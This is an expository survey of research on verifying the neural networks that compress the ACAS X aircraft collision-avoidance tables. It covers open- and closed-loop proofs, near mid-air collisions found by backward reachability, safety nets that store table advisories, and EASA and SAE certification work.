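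In 2017, Katz and colleagues listed checkable proofs as a possible improvement to Reluplex. Several groups have since worked on producing them, including the developers of NeuralSAT. These proofs can be very long because they have to cover every case the verifier considered, and property 1 alone required 1.5 million splits. The 2025 competition did not require proofs, and Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

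### What the ten properties leave out

Even a correct proof of an open-loop property, which concerns the network's output at a single moment, may have little to do with avoiding a collision. For example, property 3 states that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when the aircraft are at most 1,800 ft apart and approaching each other at 1,940 ft/s or more. Under those conditions, they meet in less than a second. Even if the ownship immediately began a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, it would move only about 22 ft sideways before they met. A useful alert would have to come much earlier, and the property does not cover those earlier moments.

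Property 4 leaves more time. The ownship is catching up with a slower aircraft ahead and, at the speeds the property covers, would reach it in 3 to 9 seconds. But the property still rules out only "clear of conflict". A network that advised a turn in the wrong direction, or alternated between left and right every second, would satisfy it.

The properties also cover a small part of the networks' possible inputs. Properties 5 to 10 each concern one of the 45 networks. Property 5 covers an intruder on the left but not the mirror-image case on the right. Its ranges for distance, direction, heading and speeds make up about six billionths of the input combinations the network accepts. This figure does not measure the property's importance, since some situations are much more common or dangerous than others. The only property that covers a network's full range of inputs is property 7, and Reluplex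 timed out on it.

The proofs leave out several parts of the system. Each proof concerns one network, but the system switches between the 45 networks during flight. It also adds online costs to the scores, so the pilot may receive a different advisory from the one in the proof. The proofs do not model how the aircraft move or how long the pilot takes to respond.

A network that violates a property may still be safe, because a later advisory can correct a poor one. This often happened with the counterexamples to the vertical tables.

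Open-loop properties of a different form could together guarantee that the advisories prevent collisions. They would have to show that whenever a collision is still avoidable, the network's advisory keeps it avoidable. The safeable regions that Jeannin and colleagues developed for the vertical tables serve this purpose, although they depend on a model of how the aircraft move. Katz and colleagues suggested combining Reluplex with that work to verify that following the networks' advisories prevents collisions.

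## Does a network with proved properties avoid collisions?

A network with proved properties does not always avoid collisions. Katz and colleagues proved six of their ten properties on the early ACAS Xu networks, but Bak and Tran later found encounters in which the same networks steer the ownship into a near mid-air collision (NMAC). In one encounter, the aircraft would have passed well apart if the system had done nothing. Other researchers have proved that smaller or simpler systems avoid every NMAC, but only at fixed speeds and with aircraft that behave almost exactly as modelled.

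These results concern closed-loop properties, which describe how the aircraft and the network behave together over a whole encounter. Each advisory changes the aircraft's course, which changes the network's next input. The usual way to prove such a property is reachability analysis, which calculates every state the aircraft can reach from a given starting state, or every state that can lead to a given end state.

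### Following encounters forwards

Julian and Kochenderfer applied this method to HCAS and VCAS, the simplified open-source systems. They divided the possible states into small cells and proceeded as follows:

1. Use ReluVal to find every advisory the network could give anywhere in each cell.
2. Start with the cells at the edge of the system's range, where an intruder first appears.
3. For each of these cells and each possible advisory, calculate a box that contains every state the aircraft could be in one second later.
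4. Mark every cell that the box touches as reachable, and repeat from there.

If the set of reachable cells stops changing and has never included an NMAC, the aircraft cannot have one in this model, however long the encounter lasts.

Suppose that in one VCAS cell the intruder is flying level, 200 to 210 ft above the ownship, and the ownship is climbing at 10 to 12 ft/s. The network may advise a descent, for which the model assumes a downward acceleration of 12.2 ft/s². One second later, the intruder is 194.1 to 206.1 ft above, and the ownship is descending at 0.2 to 2.2 ft/s. The program marks every cell that overlaps these ranges and treats the whole cell as reachable, even the parts the aircraft could never reach. So if it finds no NMAC, there is none in the model, but an NMAC that it does find may not be real.

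The analysis of HCAS used 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion ReluVal queries, which took 227 CPU-hours. In this study the ownship flew at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s. If the intruder flies straight and the ownship turns at exactly the expected rates, the two are always at least 1,046 ft apart horizontally when they lose vertical separation.

This proof no longer held when the turn rates varied slightly, because an NMAC became reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for alerts, recomputed the table and retrained the networks. The new networks alerted more often, but they stayed safe when turn rates varied by up to 0.2 degrees per second. The method could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed, as they do in the public release of HCAS. It also failed when the measured position could be wrong by 5% of the distance to the intruder. With that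 position error, many cells allowed both "strong left" and "strong right", so the modelled system could alternate between them until the aircraft met.

VCAS took only 653,600 cells and 5.5 CPU-hours. For an intruder in level flight, the networks avoid every NMAC even if the pilot's acceleration differs from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s². Allowing for this difference reduces the guaranteed vertical separation when the aircraft meet from 390 ft to 101 ft, just above the 100 ft limit.

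This range is wider than the one in the model behind the VCAS table for every advisory except "clear of conflict". Under "clear of conflict", the proof assumes that the ownship accelerates by at most 8 ft/s² up or down, compared with 10.7 ft/s² in the table's model. The proof also assumes that the intruder stays level, while the table's model includes intruder acceleration. A policy computed by dynamic programming can allow an NMAC that is unlikely enough, but a proof has to rule out every NMAC, so it may succeed only if its model excludes some of the more extreme movements.

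A pilot delay of three seconds also made NMACs reachable in VCAS. If the intruder is slightly above, the system advises a descent, but the pilot may still be following an earlier advisory to climb. Once the ownship has climbed past the intruder, the system reverses its advisory, and the same delay can then carry the ownship back the other way. An online cost that blocked a second reversal removed all the NMACs.

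### Wrong advisories that did no harm

In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues compared open-loop and closed-loop checks on the same networks. They trained 50 small networks on the horizontal table of an early prototype of ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones. The networks agreed with the table at 94.4% of its states.

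The open-loop check grouped neighbouring grid points with the same advisory into boxes, then used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to look for places inside a box where the network gave a different advisory. It covered 36,375 boxes, about 1% of the total, for 45 of the networks. The typical network gave the right advisory throughout 99.66% of the volume, but every network made some mistakes, and the worst was right in only 67% of it.

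The closed-loop check used Julian and Kochenderfer's method, with the ownship at 186 ft/s and the intruder at 142 ft/s. A grid of 6.9 million cells was too coarse to determine whether an NMAC was reachable, but the analysis with 34.6 million cells proved that none was. The mistakes in the first check therefore did not lead to an NMAC at these speeds.

Irfan and colleagues also ran the same analysis on the original table. These are the horizontal separations it could guarantee when the aircraft lost vertical separation:

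| Allowed variation in turn rate | Networks | Original table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 ft | 781 ft |
| 0.1 degrees per second | 819 ft | 410 ft |
| 0.2 degrees per second | 475 ft | 280 ft |

A near mid-air collision (NMAC) requires a horizontal separation of less than 500 ft, so with a variation of 0.1 degrees per second, the analysis proved the networks safe but did not prove the table safe. When both aircraft started at the same altitude, it proved the networks safe for variations of up to 0.5 degrees per second and the table safe for variations of up to 0.3.

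The figures are lower limits on the separation, so the true minimum may be larger. The networks may therefore be easier to analyse without being safer. But the comparison gives no sign that compression made this system worse.

### Ten encounters with the ACAS Xu networks

In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues moved on to the early ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues had analysed. These networks are harder to check because they are larger and take both aircraft's speeds as inputs. The researchers chose ten encounters, including a head-on approach, a chase from behind and several crossing paths, and followed each one with two programs, NNV and nnenum. Both programs represent the possible states as stars, the sets described in the previous section.

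NNV and nnenum both found all ten encounters safe, but each proof covers only a small set of starting positions around one encounter. NNV allowed the ownship's position to vary by 100 ft in each direction, except in one of the chases, where it ran out of memory and the position varied in only one direction. Nnenum split its sets more often and could handle variations of 5,000 ft in one direction and 200 ft in the other. The speeds were fixed, and the aircraft were always at the same altitude, so the tests used only five of the 45 networks. The system also issued an advisory every two seconds instead of every second as designed.

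One of the ten encounters was a chase in which the intruder approached from directly behind at 900 ft/s while the ownship flew at 463 ft/s. Bak and Tran found an NMAC in a similar chase at different speeds.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran aimed to cover the networks' whole range of speeds and starting positions at once. To make the problem manageable, they rounded the networks' inputs and started the analysis from the collisions.

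The first version rounded the values passed to the network, with positions on a 500 ft grid, speeds in steps of 100 ft/s and headings in steps of 1.5 degrees. The aircraft still moved continuously. Rounding leaves a limited number of possible inputs, so a program can run the network on each one and record the advisory. This requires no verifier such as Reluplex, and it works for a network of any size as long as it has few inputs.

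The analysis then went backwards:

1. Divide all possible NMACs into small groups. Each group specifies a range of positions, speeds and headings, and the advisory the ownship has just followed.
2. Calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier. The advisory determines how fast the ownship was turning, so there is no need to approximate this step.
3. Run the networks on every rounded state in that earlier set, and keep only the states in which they would have given this advisory.
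4. Repeat from the states that remain.

If no states remain, no encounter can end in that group of NMACs. If the search gets back to a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete encounter that ends in an NMAC. Bak and Tran then replayed that encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the NMAC disappeared, they made the grid finer and tried again.

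The first grid gave 1,267,200 groups. Bak and Tran made the conditions easy for the system. It knew the position and speed of both aircraft exactly, the ownship began each turn immediately and at exactly the advised rate, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. Noisy sensors or slow pilots therefore could not explain a failure. The developers' simulations had included sensor noise and manoeuvring intruders, so they could not show whether the networks alone would cause an NMAC.

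### The encounters they found

The search usually found a real NMAC within a minute. Bak and Tran describe four in detail:

| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | The system advised a right turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft still met 56 seconds later |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | The intruder approached from behind, and the system turned the ownship back into its path |
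| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | The system kept advising right turns until the aircraft were 498.5 ft apart, just inside the 500 ft limit, as they lost vertical separation |
| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | The system switched from "weak left" to "strong right" shortly before the aircraft met |

In the second encounter, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path. When the intruder was about 54,500 ft away, the system began to advise right turns, and 54 seconds later the aircraft passed within 254 ft of each other. Given their starting positions and speeds, they would have passed about 4,300 ft apart if the ownship had flown straight. This is therefore an induced NMAC, a kind that also remained in the airliner system's simulations.

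The first two encounters are unusual because the intruder flies at about 750 mph, close to the speed of sound at sea level, and the ownship at less than 100 mph. The fourth is more realistic, with speeds of about 270 mph and 76 mph.

### Where does the fault lie?

Bak and Tran call the compression unsafe in their paper's title, but they tested only the compressed system. The original table might have caused the same NMACs. To find out, someone would have to run the four encounters with the table the developers used for training, and that table is not public.

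There are reasons to suspect both the table and its compression into a network. In the fourth encounter, the advisory changed just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees, which made the network's input jump from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran think this probably caused the near mid-air collision (NMAC). A table can store the same scores at both ends, so the compression could be at fault.

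The other three encounters have no such sign. The original table minimises average cost under a model in which aircraft turn at random, so it may itself allow rare NMACs. The sXu comparison also suggests that a network can be as safe as its table, although it covered a different prototype and only one pair of speeds.

In the first encounter, the system's range of 60,760 ft was long enough for the ownship to avoid the NMAC using the existing advisories. If the ownship had started a weak left turn when the system first advised a turn, and had kept turning, it would have stayed at least 2,700 ft from the intruder's straight path. A strong right turn would also have worked. Bak and Tran suggest that the limited range may explain the encounter, because the system advised a turn as soon as it could, and they propose extending the range or adding a "do not turn" advisory. An earlier alert might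 still help, since a real intruder may not keep flying straight.

The tests also left out ACAS Xu's vertical advisories and its online costs, either of which might have prevented some of these NMACs or caused others.

### Speeds at which the rounded system is safe

Most of the NMACs involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran repeated the analysis with a faster ownship. For ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, they proved that the rounded system has no NMACs at any intruder speed in its range. The proof used a grid of 250 ft and 50 ft/s, covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. At ownship speeds from 950 to 1,000 ft/s, they found the NMAC at 964.1 ft/s. It occurs only when the aircraft are approaching each other's altitude. The rounded system was safe at these speeds when the aircraft started at the same altitude.

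A speed of 1,000 ft/s is about 680 mph, roughly the speed of sound at 30,000 ft, so the proof covers speeds that few drones reach. The proof also applies only to networks with rounded inputs, and the original networks could give a different advisory between the grid points.

The proof has another gap, because it checks for an NMAC only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at these speeds can close at more than 2,000 ft/s, so they could enter and leave the 1,000 ft wide danger zone between two checks. Bak and Tran say that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time, but they did not do this. The gap does not affect the NMACs they found, since the aircraft were too close at the moment of a check.

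For comparison, they also fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 ft/s, as Julian and Kochenderfer had done for HCAS. They proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe at these speeds in 61 seconds on a computer with 128 virtual processors. That is about two CPU-hours, compared with 227 CPU-hours for HCAS, even though the ACAS Xu networks are larger. Julian and Kochenderfer's method is slower, but its proofs apply to the networks without rounding, and it can allow for varying turn rates and sensor errors.

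### What random simulation finds

Bak and Tran also looked for NMACs by simulating encounters with random speeds and directions, under the same ideal conditions. They ran 100 batches for aircraft at the same altitude and 100 for aircraft whose altitudes were converging. Each batch had 1.5 million encounters, as many as the developers' test of the first network.

| | Same altitude | Converging altitudes |
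|---|---|---|
| Average NMACs per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in an NMAC, random simulation | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in an NMAC, backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

Simulation revealed that the system was unsafe, at least for aircraft at the same altitude. For aircraft with converging altitudes, a batch of 1.5 million encounters would usually have contained no NMACs, because an NMAC also requires the aircraft to reach the same altitude when they are close horizontally.

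Simulation gave a misleading picture of when the system fails. In the same-altitude NMACs it found among 150 million encounters, the ownship averaged 133 ft/s and the intruder 998 ft/s, and no intruder flew slower than 928 ft/s. The backward search found an NMAC with an intruder at 390 ft/s. An engineer relying on simulation alone might have wrongly concluded that only intruders near the speed of sound were dangerous.

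Neither result estimates risk in real traffic. The backward search shows that an NMAC is possible but not how likely it is, and the random simulations weighted every speed and direction equally. Encounter models built from radar data are better suited to estimating risk, but they rarely generate extreme combinations.

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, repeated the random test with a million encounters at the same altitude. They found 8 NMACs when the intruder flew straight, close to the rate in the earlier study. When the intruder turned steadily throughout, they found between 411 and 599, depending on the direction and strength of the turn. They do not report how many NMACs would have occurred without the system, so part of the increase may be because encounters with a turning intruder are more dangerous to begin with.

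The proofs for the Xu networks do not cover turning intruders. Some near mid-air collisions (NMACs) with turning intruders are unavoidable, because a faster intruder that keeps turning towards the ownship can always catch it. Sheikhi and Bak thought that existing verifiers could not yet handle the full problem, even with a straight-flying intruder, unless the system was modified to round its inputs. They proposed eight tests of increasing difficulty, the first of which varies only the intruder's starting position.

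### Checking each advisory against a safe region

Another approach uses a verifier to check whether a network gives a "safeable" advisory whenever one exists. A safeable advisory still leaves a way to prevent an NMAC. If the network passes, the guarantee that Jeannin and colleagues proved for the vertical system applies to it too, so the verifier doesn't have to follow encounters from start to finish.

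Julian and colleagues tried this with Reluplex on a set of VCAS networks. Reluplex can handle only straight boundaries, so they had to adapt the safeable regions, which have curved ones. They divided the ownship's vertical speed into steps of 2 ft/s and replaced each curve with short straight lines, always making the unsafe region slightly too large. The networks' inputs include the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation but not how quickly they are closing, so the team assumed the worst case, that the aircraft never regain horizontal separation.

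Reluplex checked the resulting 42,032 queries in 11 hours and found counterexamples for 3,957 of them, or 9.4%. In about two-thirds of these, the network gave "clear of conflict" when an alert was necessary. In one example, the aircraft were about to meet at nearly the same altitude.

Many of the other counterexamples reveal a problem with the test. If the intruder is close, the safe choice may change from "climb" to "descend" at a single point. A network passes only if it switches at exactly that point, and a network that approximates a table will always be slightly off. Julian and colleagues suggested checking only states in which at least two advisories are safeable, which would leave the network room to switch.

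Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, developed a method that handles the curved boundaries exactly. Their program first replaces the curves with straight lines and passes the simpler problem to an ordinary verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the program identifies the region around it in which every ReLU unit stays on or stays off. Within that region the network is a linear formula, so the program can check the region against the original curves and discard false alarms.

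The verification covered eight of the nine VCAS networks, each of which handles one previous advisory, and considered only intruders in level flight. The networks that follow "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, in about 20 minutes each. The six that follow a command to climb or descend all failed. The program listed every region that contained a counterexample, between 5,259 and 49,428 regions for each failed network. In one counterexample, the ownship has been told to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. The network reverses this to a descent at 1,500 ft/min or more, and an NMAC follows six seconds later.

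Teuber and colleagues achieved the two successes while ignoring "clear of conflict" advisories, which had accounted for most of the counterexamples in the earlier study. When they let the intruder climb or descend, they found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

Julian and Kochenderfer had proved VCAS safe against level intruders, so the six failures seem to contradict them. But the two studies used different networks, and they also asked different questions:

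| | Julian and Kochenderfer | Teuber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Five layers of 25 units | Six layers of 45 units |
| Starting point | Intruder at the edge of the system's range | Any state from which some advisory is safe |
| Pilot's response | Close to an expected acceleration | Any response that complies with the advisory |
| "Clear of conflict" | Included | Ignored |

Teuber and colleagues' test therefore includes states that the aircraft might never reach if the network had controlled the encounter from the start. This makes the test harder to pass, but a network that passes is also safe if the encounter begins suddenly, for example because the sensors detect the intruder late. Teuber and colleagues also used the stricter of Jeannin and colleagues' tests, in which an advisory must be safe if the pilot follows it forever. Some of the counterexamples may therefore be advisories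 that the system would correct in time.

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses networks based on VCAS to develop guarantees about how likely a failure is, not only whether one is possible.

### Work in 2026

The best-known competition for neural network verifiers still does not test whether the ACAS Xu networks avoid collisions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reused the original ten open-loop properties, with the same number of questions and the same time limit as in 2025.

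Closed-loop verifiers have a separate competition. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applies branch and bound, the approach behind the fastest open-loop verifiers, to whole control systems and tests it on nine problems from the competition's 2025 edition. In one, a car must keep a safe distance when the vehicle ahead brakes. In another, the verifier must follow a 220-unit network for 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, or two seconds in total. By comparison, the ACAS Xu networks have 300 units each, the system switches between them during flight, and the NMAC with the slow intruder took 159 seconds to develop.

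## Can the system be built so that the network need not be trusted?

The network need not be trusted if the system can override it with stored advisories from the original table. Before flight, engineers compare the network with the table and store the table's advisory for every case in which the two are not shown to agree. In flight, the system checks this store, called the safety net, and uses the network only if the store has no entry for the case. Over the range the engineers compared, the combined system therefore matches the table regardless of the network's quality, though a worse network requires a larger store.

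Proving that a network avoids collisions over a whole encounter has so far worked only under narrow conditions. Comparing the network with a table is much easier, but it shows only that the combined system behaves like the table, including any mistakes the table contains.

### One input in each branch

This invented example uses the grid of HCAS, the simplified horizontal system, whose points are spaced 9 degrees apart in direction and heading. Suppose the intruder is 5,300 ft away, 29 degrees to the left, and its heading differs from the ownship's by 100 degrees. The system rounds these values to the nearest grid point, at 5,000 ft, 27 degrees and 99 degrees, and looks for that point in the safety net. The point isn't there, which means the network gave the same advisory as the table at that point when the engineers checked. So the system runs the network and issues the network's advisory,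 "strong right".

A few seconds later, the intruder is 4,400 ft away and 33 degrees to the left, which rounds to 4,000 ft and 36 degrees. The safety net contains this point because the network wrongly gives "weak right" there. The system issues the stored advisory, "strong right", without running the network.

The safety net is a list of the network's mistakes that engineers found beforehand. It does not check the network's output during flight, so it would not catch errors caused by a memory fault that later altered the network.

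### Checking boxes of continuous states

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues designed a safety net for ACAS Xu in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). They divided the possible states into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points of the table, and checked the network throughout each box. A box passes if every advisory the network can give inside it is also the table's advisory for some part of that box. If a box fails, its part of the table goes into the safety net.

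In about 87% of the boxes, the table has only one advisory, so the network must give that advisory everywhere inside. In the rest, the network may give any of the box's advisories at any point. If these are "weak left" and "strong left", the network might only switch between them in a slightly different place from the table. But if they include both "strong left" and "strong right", a network that alternates between the two would pass the test. When Julian and Kochenderfer added position errors to HCAS, this kind of alternation led to near mid-air collisions (NMACs).

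The team first used DeepPoly, a fast program that calculates limits on the network's output but is sometimes inconclusive. It took about 15 minutes for each network design. Reluplex and a similar program, Planet, then took 48 to 63 hours on the boxes DeepPoly had left undecided. Many of the hard boxes were in places where the system must order a turn, because the scores of different advisories are close together there.

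The 304,000 boxes cover only cases in which the aircraft have already lost vertical separation, the ownship flies at 438 ft/s and the intruder flies at 414 ft/s. Including all the speeds in the table would multiply the number of boxes by 121, to about 37 million. At the same rate, checking them would take eight to ten months on the same computer.

Damour and colleagues justify the fixed speeds by saying that these are usually the worst case, and that the advisories are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. But the NMACs that Bak and Tran found in the early ACAS Xu networks suggest that other speeds need checking too. In three of the four encounters they describe in detail, the ownship flew at 140 ft/s or less.

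Christensen and colleagues give these figures for the two best designs in the 2021 study:

| | Layers of equal width | Layers of decreasing width |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the table | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| Size of the networks | 122 MB | 218 MB |
| Size of the stored extract | 162 kB | 39 kB |

The comparison of sizes is uncertain. The original paper's text gives other figures for the extracts, from about 4 kB to 974 kB. A network with six layers of 50 units takes up only about 53 kB, so 122 MB could hold about 2,300 of them. The figure for the networks therefore seems to cover much more of the system than the figure for the extracts, and a safety net for all speeds and times could be far larger than 162 kB.

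### Checking every grid point

Christensen and colleagues took a simpler approach in August 2026. They ran the HCAS and VCAS networks at every grid point, compared each advisory with the table's, and stored every point where the two differed. This method requires no verifier and covers all time values and previous advisories in both systems. They also released the networks, the stored points and the code, which the 2021 team had not done.

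For comparison, the last row of the table below shows how much memory it would take to list the lookup table's best advisory at each grid point, using one byte per point.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points in the safety net (approximate) | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
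| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of advisories | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare the combined sizes with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table would need, and report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. Much of that difference arises because HCAS and VCAS are much smaller systems than ACAS X. The plain list is a fairer comparison, because the networks reproduce only the best advisory and not the scores. The list is smaller than the combined system for both HCAS and VCAS.

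Part of the problem is that each stored point in VCAS takes up about 280 bytes, because the team preferred files that are easy to audit. They estimate that a compact format with 17 bytes per point would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB. The plain list could also shrink to about 17 MiB, since half a byte is enough to distinguish nine advisories. The network therefore saves no memory for systems of this size.

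It might do so for a larger system. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid about as fine as theirs, extended to everything the standards cover, would have 1.2 billion points for each part of ACAS Xu and 130 million for each part of ACAS Xa. The ACAS Xu figure is about 22,000 times the number of points in one part of HCAS, and the ACAS Xa figure is about 32 times the number in one part of VCAS. They warn that a safety net for the real system would be considerably larger than theirs.

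The certified ACAS Xu tables use a coarser grid than this estimate assumes, with about 90 million points in each of five tables. If a network were wrong at 2.23% of those points, as in VCAS, the safety net would hold about 10 million points. Even at 17 bytes each, they would need 170 MB, more than the 120 MB that the designers of the first networks considered small enough. A more accurate network would need a smaller safety net, but decision diagrams already reproduce the best advisory at every point of these tables in about 12 MB, without a network.

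Like the decision diagrams, this kind of safety net leaves out the scores. A combined system that always matches the table's first choice may therefore still differ from the table once an online cost rules out that choice.

### Between the grid points

Real aircraft are almost never exactly at a grid point, so Christensen and colleagues' system rounds every state to the nearest one before using either the safety net or the network. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) had already proposed this kind of rounding for ACAS Xu, on a grid that includes the table's points, and Bak and Tran used rounding in their proofs.

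Because the system rounds its inputs, its advisory is known for every state within the table's range. But the rounding error can be large. In HCAS, the direction can be off by 4.5 degrees, which at a distance of 5,000 ft shifts the intruder's assumed position about 390 ft sideways. Beyond 40,000 ft, the grid points are 8,000 ft apart, so the distance can be off by 4,000 ft.

Whether this changes the system's behaviour depends on how the original table treats such states, and the sources disagree. Christensen and colleagues say the original systems interpolate, meaning they average the scores of neighbouring points, and call their own rounding a deliberate departure. MathWorks also says that ACAS Xu has to interpolate, and warns that a bad choice of method can cause collisions. But Julian and colleagues, who worked with the prototype table, report that the horizontal logic uses the nearest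 point's score and only the vertical logic averages. Katz and colleagues likewise contrast the network's continuous output with a "discrete" table.

Julian and colleagues' account is the most convincing because they are the most direct source, and Christensen and colleagues, who claim the opposite, cite Julian and colleagues' papers for it. The terminology may have caused some of the confusion, since engineers often call taking the nearest value "nearest-neighbour interpolation". If Julian and colleagues are right, rounding reproduces the horizontal prototype's behaviour between grid points but changes the vertical prototype's behaviour there.

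Rounding instead of averaging can change the advisory, because averaging scores may select one that is best at none of the surrounding grid points, which rounding never does. Rounding also removes the smooth changes between grid points that Julian and colleagues credited for their first network's better results in simulation.

The boxes in the 2021 study cover all the states between the grid points, so they avoid rounding, but they allow the network some freedom wherever the table's advisories differ within a box. Christensen and colleagues' guarantee covers only points, and they leave extending it to continuous regions for future work.

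### The state of the rules

Aviation authorities are still writing the rules for machine learning. The most developed guidance in Europe is EASA's concept paper on machine learning applications. Issue 02 appeared in March 2024 (EASA, 2026, *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*) and covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that cooperate with people and may act under their oversight (Level 2).

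EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026. It adds Level 3, in which a system operates with little or no human intervention, and other techniques, such as reinforcement learning. EASA set a 12 August deadline for comments and in September still described it as a proposed issue.

Binding rules are further off. EASA published its first proposal for detailed specifications in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. This proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. A second will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

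Industry is writing its own standard through SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE. SAE numbers it ARP6983 (AS6983 in older papers) and EUROCAE numbers it ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. The committee missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

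The first edition will not be enough for a network that chooses collision avoidance advisories, because it excludes software above Level C and software that chooses ACAS Xa advisories needs the stricter Level B. Its restriction to models that learn from labelled examples and do not change after deployment would suit these networks. A safety net doesn't obviously solve the problem of the software level, because for most inputs the network's advisory still reaches the pilot without any check in flight.

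A manufacturer might instead argue that the network is just a compressed data file, since engineers have compared its output with the table at every point the system can use. If the authority accepted this, the network might qualify as an equivalent alternative, which the ACAS Xa standard allows.

### Which objectives the comparison meets

EASA calls its approach to machine learning "learning assurance". Developers can't trace each part of a trained network to a requirement, as they can with conventional code, so EASA asks for evidence about the data, the training and the resulting model. According to the agency, quoted in Aviation Today (2021), the main challenge is to guarantee that training on sampled data will "generalize with an adequate performance on unseen operational data".

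A safety net for ACAS X largely avoids this challenge, because the table already contains the correct advisory for every rounded input the system can use. Christensen and colleagues argued that their comparison meets or partly meets eleven of the objectives in Issue 02. The first two columns below summarise the main parts of their argument, and the third lists what it leaves open.

| Objective | What the comparison provides | What it leaves open |
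|---|---|---|
| Set limits on how much worse the model may do on new data (LM-04, LM-14) | No errors at any grid point | Differences from a table that averages between points |
| Verify the model against its requirements, both after training and in its final form (LM-10, IMP-11) | A comparison with the table at every grid point | Whether the table itself is right |
| Show that the model is stable, including in extreme cases (LM-12, IMP-09) | Coverage of all extreme cases on the grid | A small change in the input may still lead to a different advisory |
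| Show that the model is robust in adverse conditions (LM-13, IMP-10) | A simple check that detects inputs outside the table's range | Sensor errors that stay within the range |
| Confirm that verification is complete (LM-16, IMP-12) | An exact count of the points checked | Anything the grid omits |

The argument is strongest for verification against requirements. If the requirement is to match the table, a complete comparison can prove that it is met, which no sample of tests could do. However, engineers should run the comparison with the final software on the type of computer used in the aircraft, because differences in rounding can change the advisory.

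The argument is weaker for stability and robustness. The comparison shows that the combined system is as stable as a table that uses the nearest point, but such a table can switch from a left turn to a right turn between neighbouring points. The comparison does not show how the aircraft would behave if the sensors repeatedly placed the intruder on the wrong side of the boundary between two such points.

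Proposed Issue 03 splits the objective on new data into two parts, so developers would have to estimate the limits in advance and then confirm them by testing. The comparison meets the second part, but Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the usual statistical estimates are too loose to meet the first for large networks.

All of this is their reading of the objectives, not a decision by EASA. The agency's framework also covers matters that a comparison with a table cannot address, such as whether pilots understand the system's limits and can override it.

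The 2021 team had also prepared a certification argument for their design, with about 120 linked claims, assumptions and pieces of evidence. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), by Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, developed this argument further and based it on the draft SAE and EUROCAE standard.

### Systems without a reference table

The method works for ACAS X because dynamic programming had already produced a complete table and each network has only a few inputs. Most uses of machine learning in aviation lack both advantages. For example, developers are training networks to find runways in camera images, but no table gives the correct answer for every possible image.

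Nobody could make a table that covers every possible image. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value can take 256 levels, there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images, compared with 2.2 million grid points in HCAS. Developers therefore have to test the network on a sample of images and argue that it will also work on images it has never seen, which is the problem EASA described in 2021.

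If engineers had correct answers for only some inputs, they could guarantee the system's behavior only on those inputs. They could store the correct answer for every image on which they had seen the network fail, but the stored answers would not cover a slightly different image in flight. ACAS X can round any state to a grid point that the engineers have checked. Camera images have no comparable grid, because two images that are almost identical pixel by pixel may need different answers.

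### Errors in the table

With a safety net, the table is the specification, so the table's advisory replaces the network's wherever the two differ, even if the network's is better. Irfan and colleagues, for example, could sometimes prove that their small-drone networks were safe when they could not prove that the table was. Adding a safety net to those networks might invalidate the proof and would not necessarily improve safety.

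An early version of the airliner tables alerted far too often on parallel approaches, and another version, Run 13, advised "do not climb" in an encounter where obeying would cause a near mid-air collision. If engineers had compressed either version into a network and added a safety net, the combined system would have reproduced these faults, and the comparison with the table would have shown full agreement.

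The HCAS and VCAS tables are a weaker reference still. Julian and Kochenderfer describe both as "notional systems", and the tables have not had the years of tuning and review that the standardised ones have. In the public release of HCAS, both aircraft fly at the same speed, and Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove their networks safe in that case. Christensen and colleagues' safety net reproduces the table in that release exactly, but this does not show that the table prevents collisions.

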